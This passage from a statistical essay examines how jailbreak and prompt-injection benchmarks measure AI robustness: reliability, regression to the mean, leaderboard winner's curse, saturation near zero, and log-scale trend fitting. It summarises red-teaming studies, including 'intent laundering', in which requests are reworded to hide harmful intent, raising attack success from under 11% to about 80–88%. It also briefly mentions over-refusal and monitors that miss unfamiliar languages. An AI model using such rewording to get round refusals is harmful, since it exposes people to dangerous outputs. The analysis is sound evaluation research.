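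There is less evidence on safety benchmarks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. Gringras then estimated how reliably a model's overall safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind.

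The first account of the study, a post called *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a reliability of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. It concluded that no overall safety score built from the data had a reliability above zero. That conclusion was too strong, because the interval was also consistent with a fairly reliable score. In a revision dated October 2026, Gringras put the estimate at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and wrote that the data cannot show the reliability to be zero.

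The interval is so wide because the revised estimate rests on five models; the sixth had no valid results on sycophancy. The estimate also varies with the analysis, from 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark to 0.37 with a method that can include all six models and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Much of the problem is that the models' relative safety depended on the benchmark. This dependence accounted for about 59% of the variance in the analysis. Gringras projected that even a much larger study, with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, would reach a reliability of only 0.51.

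An interval this wide permits almost any correction. Suppose a forecaster finds that a 10-point rise in the overall safety score goes with a 2-point fall in ASR. The true fall is 2.3 points if the reliability is 0.879 and 8 points if it is 0.251. As the reliability approaches zero, the correction grows without limit. Regression calibration and SIMEX, two standard corrections for noisy predictors, don't solve this problem because they also require an estimate of the noise's size. None of the four benchmarks measures jailbreaks, so the reliability estimate shouldn't be applied to ASRs anyway.

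### Does capability predict robustness?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

The data come from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models.

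Noise could be hiding a stronger relationship. If GPQA had a reliability of 0.8 and the robustness measure one of 0.5, the true correlation would be

0.31 / √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

Those reliabilities are illustrative assumptions, and 0.5 may be too low for a test with 4,700 attacks. But all the attacks came from one competition and covered 44 scenarios, so the results may predict robustness against other attackers less reliably. Even a correlation of 0.49 would leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained. For the true correlation to be 0.8, both reliabilities would have to be around 0.39.

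The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. If the plot includes all 19, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. Dividing both ends by the same 0.63 gives −0.26 to 1.06, which still includes zero and now extends above 1, the maximum possible correlation. Correcting for attenuation makes the estimate larger but adds no evidence that the relationship exists.

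Later studies found correlations of almost the same size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of −0.31 between scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and the ASRs of 13 models, which was not statistically significant. The sign is negative because a lower ASR means more robustness. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues reported −0.28 for 16 models, using MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the three results were independent, they would combine to a correlation of about 0.30 in size, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.55. Because the studies share some models, the true uncertainty is greater. A weak relationship seems likely, but these studies can't rule out that there is none.

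The strength of the relationship may also depend on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) used language models as attackers and found a much stronger one (R² = 0.83) after excluding four early Llama models that were unusually robust for their capability.

The UK AI Security Institute explains the weak relationship by attributing the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language that a weaker monitoring model does not. Davies (2025), also from the institute, gives a similar account in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability and sees a slight positive trend in the plot, but credits the largest gains in robustness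 to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

This explanation fits pairs of models with similar capability and different robustness. Dziemian and colleagues point to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond but had ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Each model faced thousands of attempts, so chance can't account for the gap. Part of the gap arises because Kimi K2 can't process images and so skipped the scenarios that involved operating a computer screen, where Gemini was weakest. But Gemini's ASR was still 8.9% in the scenarios based on other software tools.

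Investment and capability could both matter. A true correlation of 0.49 with capability would leave plenty of room for investment to explain the rest.

### When a regression has several predictors

A forecaster would put capability and investment into one regression to separate their effects. Noise in one predictor then biases the other's coefficient as well as its own.

Suppose, with the same persistence figures as before, that some developers adopt a new safeguard that does nothing. Their previous models already had true ASRs 10 points lower than everyone else's, so with a persistence of 0.9 their new models are 9 points lower. The forecaster controls for the previous ASR, but if that ASR has a reliability of 0.6 within each group, its coefficient is only 0.54. The regression then attributes 5.4 points of the gap to the earlier lead and the other 3.6 points to the safeguard.

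Release dates can pick up false effects in the same way, even though they are measured without error. Suppose only capability affects the ASR, and a rise of one standard deviation in true capability lowers it by 10 points. Suppose also that true capability and release date have a correlation of 0.8, and that capability scores have a reliability of 0.8. The regression will show a fall of 5.9 points for capability and 3.3 points for each standard deviation of release date. The forecaster would find an improvement over time that capability doesn't seem to explain, and might credit it to better defences.

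The bias can also make capability's effect look too large. If capability and investment tend to rise together, and the forecaster has only crude data on investment, the estimated effect of capability will include some of the effect of investment. When several predictors are noisy, a coefficient can be too large or too small, or even have the wrong sign.

### When errors are correlated

Attenuation weakens a relationship only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If they are correlated, the formula gains a second term:

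observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ₁λ₂) + error correlation × √((1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂))

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two reliabilities. Consider two safety benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.6 that use the same judge. If the judge tends to misread the same models on both, the errors might have a correlation of 0.75. Two benchmarks with no true relationship would then show a correlation of 0.3. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be 0.6.

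The data from Nguyen, Guo and colleagues contain an error of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's count, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. They warn against reading the figure as robustness. The automatic checks put its ASR at 11.4%. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the more capable models in their comparison with MMLU-Pro, so its artificially low ASR makes capability look more protective than it was. The comparison also left out GPT-5, a capable model with an above-average ASR of 26.3%, and GPT-5.4, whose ASR of 12.6% was below average. With 16 models, a few such cases could noticeably change a correlation of −0.28.

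Correlated errors can also make a lead in robustness look more durable than it is. In the persistence example, noise made up 40% of the variance in scores. If the same judge misreads a developer's style in every generation, part of the error carries over from one score to the next. An error correlation of 0.5 would raise the estimated persistence from 0.54 to 0.74, and errors that repeated exactly would raise it to 0.94, above the true value of 0.9.

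## Regression to the mean: why selected results mislead

Reliability determines how far an extreme score will move back towards the average on a second test, just as it determines how much a noisy predictor flattens a slope. People usually retest the attack that broke the model most often, or the model with the best score, rather than choosing at random. Such results tend to be less extreme the second time even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. In jailbreak testing, it can make a useless patch look effective or a stable model look as if it is getting worse.

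### From Galton's families to a formula

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of about 930 adult children of 205 couples with the average height of each child's parents. Children deviated from the general average by two thirds as much as their parents, so parents 3 inches above average had children about 2 inches above it. Galton's explanation was that children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose heights average out.

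But the effect also runs from children to parents. In the same data, a man 3 inches above average had parents who were typically only 1 inch above it. Inheritance can't explain this, because children don't pass height on to their parents. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls it "a point not about genetics but about statistics". Regression to the mean appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone selects extreme values of one.

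Noise in a test score makes the correlation imperfect. An attack that scores far above average has probably had some luck with the requests, the responses or the judge, and that luck does not carry over to a retest. The reliability gives the share of the attack's excess over the average that remains, on average:

expected retest = average + reliability × (first result − average)

The expected retest score equals the first score when reliability is 1 and the overall average when reliability is 0. The formula assumes a linear relationship between the two scores and independent noise in each test.

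### Patching an attack and testing again

As an illustration, take a developer that tests many attack families (groups of attacks that share a technique) on 50 requests each. Their true ASRs average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a variance of 64. The noise variance for an ASR of 20% on 50 requests is about 32, so the reliability is 64/96, or 0.67. One family succeeds on 19 of its 50 requests, an ASR of 38%. The developer trains the model to resist that family and tests it again on fresh requests. If the patch does nothing at all, the expected result is

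20 + 0.67 × (38 − 20) = 32%

The developer would see the score fall by six points on average. Single retests would vary around 32% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so roughly one useless patch in six would be followed by a score of 24% or lower.

*Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group they chose based on its first result. Both conditions hold here. With 500 requests per family, the reliability would be 0.95 and the expected retest result would be 37%.

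Senn simulated 1,000 people whose blood pressure was measured twice with no treatment in between, and the average did not change. But if doctors recalled only the 285 people whose first reading was high, they would see that group's average fall by more than 2 mmHg and miss the people whose readings had gone from normal to high. The developer in the example likewise never retests the families with ordinary first scores, some of which would now score higher.

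The remedy is a control. The developer can run the same attack family on the unpatched model at the same time as the patched one:

| | First test | Retest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched model | 38% | 24% | 14 points |
| Unpatched model | 38% | 32% | 6 points |

In this illustration, the patch lowered the ASR by 8 points, not 14, because the relevant comparison is between the two retests. Senn warns that even researchers who have a control group often mistakenly look at the change within each group instead of the difference between groups at the end.

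Fifty requests are too few for that comparison, because the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 9 points. With 500 requests for each version, it would be under 3 points. A developer who can run only a limited number of requests should use a small test to find the worst attacks and keep most of the requests for the retest.

If the old version is no longer running, the developer can patch a random half of the high-scoring families and use the rest as controls. The estimate of the patch's effect will be too low if the patch also protects against the control families. Testing each high-scoring family a second time before patching also works, because selection does not inflate the second score.

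### Which average the result moves towards

The size of the expected fall depends on which group's average an analyst compares the result with. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a commentary on how researchers explain regression to the mean, gives the example of a male student who might be expected to gain or lose weight, depending on whether the analyst uses the average for all students or for men only.

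The expected retest score of an attack family also depends on which average the analyst uses. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks were among the most successful in their benchmark. If role-play families average 35% and their true ASRs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a role-play family that scores 38% on 50 requests has an expected retest score of about 36%. The expected score was 32% when calculated from the average for all attacks. Analysts can get either answer from the same data, so they should choose the group before they see the retest, or use a control, which avoids the choice.

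### When the most robust model seems to get worse

The lowest ASR at release is probably due in part to luck, so that model's ASR tends to rise when it is retested. On a 200-request benchmark with an average ASR of 20% and a reliability of 0.6, a model with an ASR of 11% at release has an expected ASR of 14.6% on retest, an increase of about a third with no change in the model or the attacks. Observers could easily blame the increase on an update that weakened the safeguards, or conclude that attackers had improved their methods.

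The model ranked least robust also tends to score better when retested. A regulator that writes to the developer with the worst score will often see a better result next time, whether or not the developer acts on the letter.

Retesting every model helps show whether a rise in the leader's attack success rate (ASR) comes from stronger attacks or from regression to the mean. Stronger attacks should raise the average for the whole field, while regression to the mean moves the best and worst scores toward the average and leaves the average about the same. A third test also helps, because a lucky first score affects only the first comparison. If the leader's ASR goes from 11% to 15% and then to 19%, luck in the first test can't explain the second rise.

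### Why a record line falls through luck alone

Charts of progress often show a record line, which tracks the best result so far. For jailbreaks, that is the lowest ASR of any model. The line can never rise, so a lucky score can lower it but an unlucky one has no effect.

If ten models all have a true ASR of 20% and each is tested on about 400 requests, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, below the true rate.

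| Models tested so far | Expected record ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% |
| 5 | 17.7% |
| 10 | 16.9% |
| 20 | 16.3% |
| 50 | 15.5% |

On average, about two of the nine models after the first would set a new record, and each record might be announced separately. The apparent progress depends on how many models testers have scored, so it would speed up in a year with many releases. A record line can also hide deterioration. If the next ten models all had a true ASR of 22%, the line would most likely stay near 17%.

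When a forecaster is deciding whether the last few records show continued progress, regression to the mean is less of a problem if all the models were tested on the same requests, because an unusually easy or hard set of requests then moves every score in the same direction.

Selection can also happen before a score is published. A developer might test five equally robust candidate versions of a model on separate samples of 200 requests and release the one with the lowest ASR. If the true ASR is 20%, the reported ASR will be about 3.3 points too low on average. An outside tester would then find a higher ASR even if neither party had made a mistake.

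### How large the winner's curse is on AI leaderboards

Statisticians call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the winner's curse on 14 AI benchmarks. These benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service and general question answering, but not jailbreaks. Higher scores are better on them, so luck inflates the leader's score instead of lowering it.

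Selecting the higher-scoring of two models overstates its performance more when their true success rates are close. In a simulation, two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% each attempt 500 tasks. The higher score is on average 1.2 points above that model's true rate, and the weaker model scores higher 43% of the time. If the true rates are 10 points apart, the inflation is less than 0.01 points.

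On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true rates, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by re-running the contest on random samples of the tasks. The method is called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks on the benchmark and m is a smaller number. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, their default is m = 268, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each task together.
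2. Find the winner on those tasks and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500. The result is the estimated inflation, which is then subtracted from the leader's published score.

The ordinary bootstrap draws a full 500 tasks each time. It treats the observed gaps between models as real when they are partly noise, so it underestimates how much luck affects which model ranks first when scores are close. The m-out-of-N bootstrap draws fewer tasks, which adds enough noise to obscure small gaps but not large ones. In simulations based on a real leaderboard, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and the m-out-of-N bootstrap reduced it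 to 0.21.

Xu and colleagues also tried pulling every score towards an average, much as the retest formula does, and this left an error of 1.10 points. The method assumes that the models' true scores follow a particular smooth distribution, which probably fits poorly when a leaderboard has many models close together at the top. Forecasters who apply the retest formula to a leaderboard could undercorrect for the same reason.

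The full procedure, called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), also uses the draws to estimate each model's chance of holding each rank, and it groups models into tiers when the data can't separate them. Xu and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can fix real software problems, using the 173 entries on a February 2026 leaderboard. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%. RULER lowered both scores by 0.90 points to 78.3% and put 13 systems in the top tier. It estimated the two leaders' chances of ranking first at 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third-placed system's at 26.4%.

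The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points, so any one of those seven is weak evidence of a better system. Inflation distorts the year's total rise less, because the earlier records were inflated too, and much of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from another. If the inflation was 0.6 points at the start of a year and 0.9 at the end, luck added only 0.3 points to the year's rise.

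The adjustments on the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. On 12 benchmarks the top tier contained more than one model. Six of the results show what drives the differences:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Adjustment | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |
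| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 points | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 points | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and models, but the telecom test has a clear leader, so luck had less influence on who came first.

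Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They picked the leading model on one half and scored it on the other, where its score was 2.38 points lower on average. This drop is a direct measurement of regression to the mean in AI models. Their correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

The adjustments are still rough. The method overcorrects when the leader is far ahead. In the simulated contest with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true inflation was almost zero. The size of the adjustment also depends on the choice of m. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment was 1.12 points before Xu and colleagues averaged it over the two tied leaders, and smaller draws raised it to as much as 1.91. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for models that respond differently on another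 run, judge errors or developers who publish only their best results.

The same mechanism applies to jailbreak benchmarks, because it requires only noisy scores and someone who picks the best one. Jailbreak benchmarks often have just 50 to 500 requests, the range where Xu and colleagues found most of their larger adjustments. The sizes of those adjustments can't be applied directly to jailbreak benchmarks, since they depend on how closely matched the models are and how similarly they respond to the same requests. As a rough upper guide, if ten models all had a true ASR of 20% and each was tested on a separate set of 200 requests, the lowest score would be on average about 4.4 percentage points below the true rate.

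### Evidence from safety tests

No published study seems to have measured regression to the mean on a jailbreak leaderboard. A simple way to do so would be to test the models with the lowest ASRs on fresh requests, using the same attacks and judge, and see how far their ASRs rose.

The closest thing to a retest is in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which introduces 155 test cases for AI agents and reports three runs of 60 of them. The overall attack success rate was fairly stable, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But with about two cases per category, one more success raises a category's rate by about 50 percentage points. All three runs also used the same cases, so they can't show how much the results depended on which cases were chosen, and nobody had selected those cases for extreme results.

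Attack research offers weaker evidence of regression to the mean. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the attack success rates that earlier papers had reported. They point to different definitions of success, newer models and attacks that transfer poorly from one model to another. Regression to the mean could also have contributed, since researchers are more likely to publish an attack that scored well, but there is no estimate of how much.

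Large reversals usually have a cause other than chance. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites requests beat one called DeepInception by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 points after the researchers changed how many responses each attack could generate. Chance can't plausibly produce a swing of 82 points, even in a sample of only 50 requests.

Maple and colleagues avoided one form of the winner's curse in their own benchmark. They chose each attack's settings by its ASR on about 15 development prompts, then measured the attack on different prompts. Lucky scores on the development prompts therefore did not inflate the published results.

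Their choice of harmful requests is more vulnerable to regression to the mean. They screened about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, so every prompt they kept had a screening unsafe rate of at least 17%. When they later gave the 264 chosen prompts to a panel of eight models with no attack, the unsafe rate was 11%. For prompts about violent crime, it was under 2% (3 of 192 responses). Regression to the mean predicts a fall, because some prompts will have passed the screening through a chance response or a judge error. But the two panels were different, so the fall could also be because the models in the second panel were safer.

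Building a benchmark from requests that old models answered can create false progress if a chart keeps those models' screening scores. In an extreme example, an old and a new model each comply with a random 10% of requests, and a tester keeps only the requests that the old model answered. The old model has an ASR of 100% on that benchmark and the new one has 10%, but the old model would also score 10% if the tester ran it again. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the false gap would be smaller, but testers can still remove it by retesting the old models after choosing the requests.

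## What happens when benchmark scores approach zero

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them fail it. As developers train models to refuse the requests on a fixed list, scores fall towards zero and the gaps between models shrink. The benchmark is saturated once chance and a few badly chosen requests account for most of the remaining differences.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the best possible result. If they are indistinguishable but far from that result, the benchmark has only stagnated. For example, a benchmark with five models stuck at an ASR of 30% would be stagnant, while one with five models at 1% would be saturated.

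One saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap's standard error. It rated 29 of 60 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and similar abilities as highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, it treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so 400 questions count as 20, and models look more alike than they are. Using the real number of questions hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Small tests were more saturated than large ones, partly because the index depends on standard errors, which are larger for small tests.

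### How much risk a score of zero allows

A model that refuses all 400 requests on a benchmark could still have a true ASR of about 0.75%. If the true ASR is p, the chance of 400 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^400, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.75%. The usual formula nevertheless gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the true ASR is certainly zero.

The rule of three states that after no successes in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. If a jailbreak test makes 50 requests and none succeeds, the 95% interval for the true attack success rate (ASR) still extends to about 6%.

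Near-duplicate requests raise this limit, just as they increase the standard error. If the 400 requests are really 100 groups of four that the model treats alike, the limit is 3%.

Zero failures on an individual prompt are much weaker evidence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a safety test with three responses to each prompt, in which 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Three trials are too few for the 3/n shortcut, and the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 63%. A prompt that draws a harmful response one time in ten would still produce no failures in three trials 73% of the time.

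### Telling two robust models apart

If two models with true attack success rates of 0.5% and 2% are each tested on 200 requests, attacks succeed on average once against the better model and four times against the worse one. The models tie in about 7.5% of such tests, and the better model has the higher measured rate in about 4.5%, so the test fails to rank it first about 12% of the time.

Even when the better model gets the better score, the evidence is usually weak. The difference would be significant at the 5% level in only about one comparison in ten under Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small counts. Reaching significance in four comparisons out of five would take about 1,000 requests per model.

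Over a million attempts, the gap of 1.5 percentage points is the difference between 5,000 successful jailbreaks and 20,000, even though it looks negligible on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%.

The harm from a low failure rate also depends on how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rates are 2.2% on self-harm and 4.9% on hate and toxicity. Multiplying these by estimates of how often users raise each topic gives about 11 failures per million messages for self-harm and 69 for hate and toxicity, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use.

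### How log scales and zero counts bend a trend

A forecaster can make small ASRs visible by plotting them on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 2% to 1% then takes up as much space as a fall from 40% to 20%, and a constant percentage decline appears as a straight line. The logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), is almost identical to the logarithmic scale near zero and also spreads out scores near 100%.

Both scales also magnify noise. With 200 requests, the standard error is about 14% of the score at an ASR of 20%, but about 100% of the score at 0.5%. An ordinary least-squares line gives the newest, noisiest scores the same weight as the older, more reliable ones.

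Weighting the scores by their estimated precision only partly solves this. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* explains that a log or logit score and its estimated variance depend on the same count, and that the resulting correlation can cause substantial bias in small samples. When an ASR is low by chance, its log or logit score also has a larger standard error and gets less weight, which pulls the average up.

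A score of zero causes a bigger problem because it has no logarithm. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) examined 133 articles that used logarithms or related methods. Of the 48 articles that had zeros in their data, 48% added a constant to the data and 31% dropped the zeros.

Dropping scores of zero removes evidence of progress. A model with a true ASR of 0.125% scores zero on 200 requests about 78% of the time. Otherwise it scores at least 0.5%, four times its true rate. An analyst who keeps only the nonzero scores therefore makes the most robust models look much worse than they are.

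Adding a constant lets the analyst keep every model, but the choice of constant affects the slope. Suppose the true ASR falls by 75% with each generation, from 8% to 2%, 0.5% and 0.125%, and attacks succeed on 16, 4, 1 and 0 of 200 requests. The table shows the estimated improvement when an analyst adds the same constant to each count, takes logarithms and fits a straight line.

| Constant added to each count | Estimated fall in ASR per generation |
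|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 (one percentage point) | 52% |

A tiny constant turns the zero into an extreme outlier and steepens the line. A large one flattens the line because it raises the low scores proportionally more than the high ones. The error grows with extrapolation. Over four more generations, the ASR would fall 256-fold on the true trend, but the fitted lines predict reductions ranging from 18-fold to 12,000-fold.

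According to *Logs with zeros?* (2022), results depend on the units of the outcome whatever constant is added before taking the log. For example, adding 1 to an ASR in percentage points is not the same as adding 1 to a count of successes.

Adding a constant does less damage when an analyst wants an interval for a single score. In simulations, *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* found that a correction of 0.5 made logit intervals accurate even for proportions near 0% and 100%. For a trend, a regression that models the counts directly is better because it can handle zeros. A Poisson regression on the same four counts estimates a fall of 77% per generation, close to the true 75%.

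### Why an S-shaped curve gives an unreliable limit

A forecaster may instead fit an S-shaped curve, which changes slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at a limit. For a jailbreak test, the limit would be the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after defences stop improving. Saturated data contain very little information about this limit.

Suppose attacks succeed on 6, 4 and 3 of 200 requests against three successive models. A curve that falls by 29% per generation towards zero fits these counts to within a quarter of a success, and so does a curve that levels off at 1%. For ten generations later, the first curve predicts an attack success rate of about 0.05% and the second predicts 1%, a 20-fold difference.

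In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to record scores on five capability benchmarks. For HumanEval, a coding test with a maximum score of 100%, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%. That curve had four parameters but was fitted to only ten data points, and by the study's measure it fit only slightly better than a straight line. Fitting curves the same way to jailbreak test scores could produce a negative attack success rate (ASR).

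Forecasts may more often err in the other direction, predicting too little further progress. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and it advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Because the refusal rate rises as the ASR falls, setting the refusal ceiling too low sets the ASR floor too high.

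### When some requests aren't harmful

Scores can also level off above zero because of faults in the test. False positives from the judge create one such floor, and harmless requests create another. If a share h of the requests are harmless and the model answers all of them,

observed ASR = h + (1 − h) × ASR on the harmful requests

If 5% of a benchmark's requests are harmless, two models with true attack success rates of 0.5% and 2% would score about 5.5% and 6.9%. The worse model is four times as vulnerable, but its score is only 26% higher. Better safeguards can't bring either score below 5%.

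Chouldechova and colleagues found many requests of this kind in the set of 160 discussed earlier. Chu and co-authors wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI. Even with no jailbreak, the ASR was 80% to 94% in some categories. The adult-content requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid adult websites charge customers.

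Many of the ten requests in the political category only asked whether the model could help with a forbidden activity. Chu and co-authors reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. This high score is weak evidence of unsafe behaviour, because only one of the requests was a clear violation, and a model that refused it and answered the rest would have an ASR of 90%.

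A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the model really did answer the request. Someone has to review the requests themselves.

Harmless requests can also create false trends. Suppose a developer's new model refuses half of the harmless 5%, perhaps because it has become overcautious. Its ASR falls by 2.5 points, more than the gap between the two models above. If the developer later corrects this, the ASR rises by 2.5 points and the model appears less safe.

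### When a low score depends on the wording

A score near zero can also mislead because the requests are too easy to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined HarmBench and AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter both work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI.

The first check, for duplicates, used a language model to score how similar each pair of requests was, with 1 meaning identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from a set of school maths problems. At the same threshold, 16% of HarmBench requests were duplicates, far fewer than in AdvBench but more than the 3.5% in its maths sample.

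Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, which reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 520 independent requests would put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the true attack success rate, but with 207 requests the bound rises to 1.4%.

They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the openly incriminating wording but keep the harmful aim, which they call intent laundering. They tested ten models on the original and rewritten versions, and did the same with the requests from StrongREJECT, the benchmark whose judge was discussed earlier.

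| Request set | Requests tested | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The original AdvBench scores were saturated for most of the models. Seven of the ten answered five or fewer of the 207 requests, and even the difference between zero and five is not significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 0%. After the requests were rewritten, their attack success rates were 81% and 96%, a gap of more than four standard errors that the original scores did not show.

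Judge error can't explain the rise. GPT-5.1 was also the judge, and its safety verdicts matched the majority view of three experts on 90 of 100 responses. The standard for success was stricter for the rewritten requests, because a response had to be both unsafe and usable in practice.

But the rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings, and Maple and colleagues found role-play attacks to be among the most effective in their benchmark. The rewriting study did not separate this change from the removal of the obvious words, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the removal. The rewritten requests are in effect jailbreaks, so models unsurprisingly resist them less well than blunt requests.

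The low original scores may still be accurate for people who ask bluntly, but they are misleadingly low as a measure of robustness in general. The rule of three doesn't correct this, because its limit of 1.4% applies only to requests like those on the list. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely use such obvious wording, which is plausible, but their experiments did not look at real misuse.

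The study also can't show whether robustness is improving, because it did not compare successive versions of the same models on the rewritten requests. A fall in ASR on AdvBench from 20% to zero could reflect better safeguards in general or just better recognition of AdvBench's vocabulary. To tell which, a forecaster would need scores for several model generations on both the original and rewritten requests.

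### What a saturated test can still show

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid benchmark saturates, meaning scores approach its limit, models may have mastered the task. For a jailbreak test, that would mean the attacks it includes no longer work.

Such a test may also be worth continuing to run as a check against backsliding. Suppose an old model refused all 400 requests on a benchmark. If its successor's true ASR is 3%, the successor will fail on about 12 requests, and Fisher's test will detect the increase about 98% of the time. If the true ASR has risen only to 1%, the test will detect the increase about 20% of the time.

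The check is therefore good at detecting a broken safeguard but not a small decline. It could detect a change like the rise of more than five points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A continued score of zero is less informative, especially as the attacks become outdated.

Full responses may contain information that the scores no longer capture. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this for capabilities, using only problems that the models had solved. A language model compared pairs of solutions from different models, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder problems. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error when using scores alone.

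The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because scores alone could only predict that each new model would match the average of the earlier ones. The method was also unreliable over time. In maths and science, it failed to beat that simple prediction in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The study did not cover jailbreaks, where a refusal takes the place of a correct solution, and a one-line refusal gives a judge much less to compare.

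## What hours and dollars to a jailbreak can and cannot show

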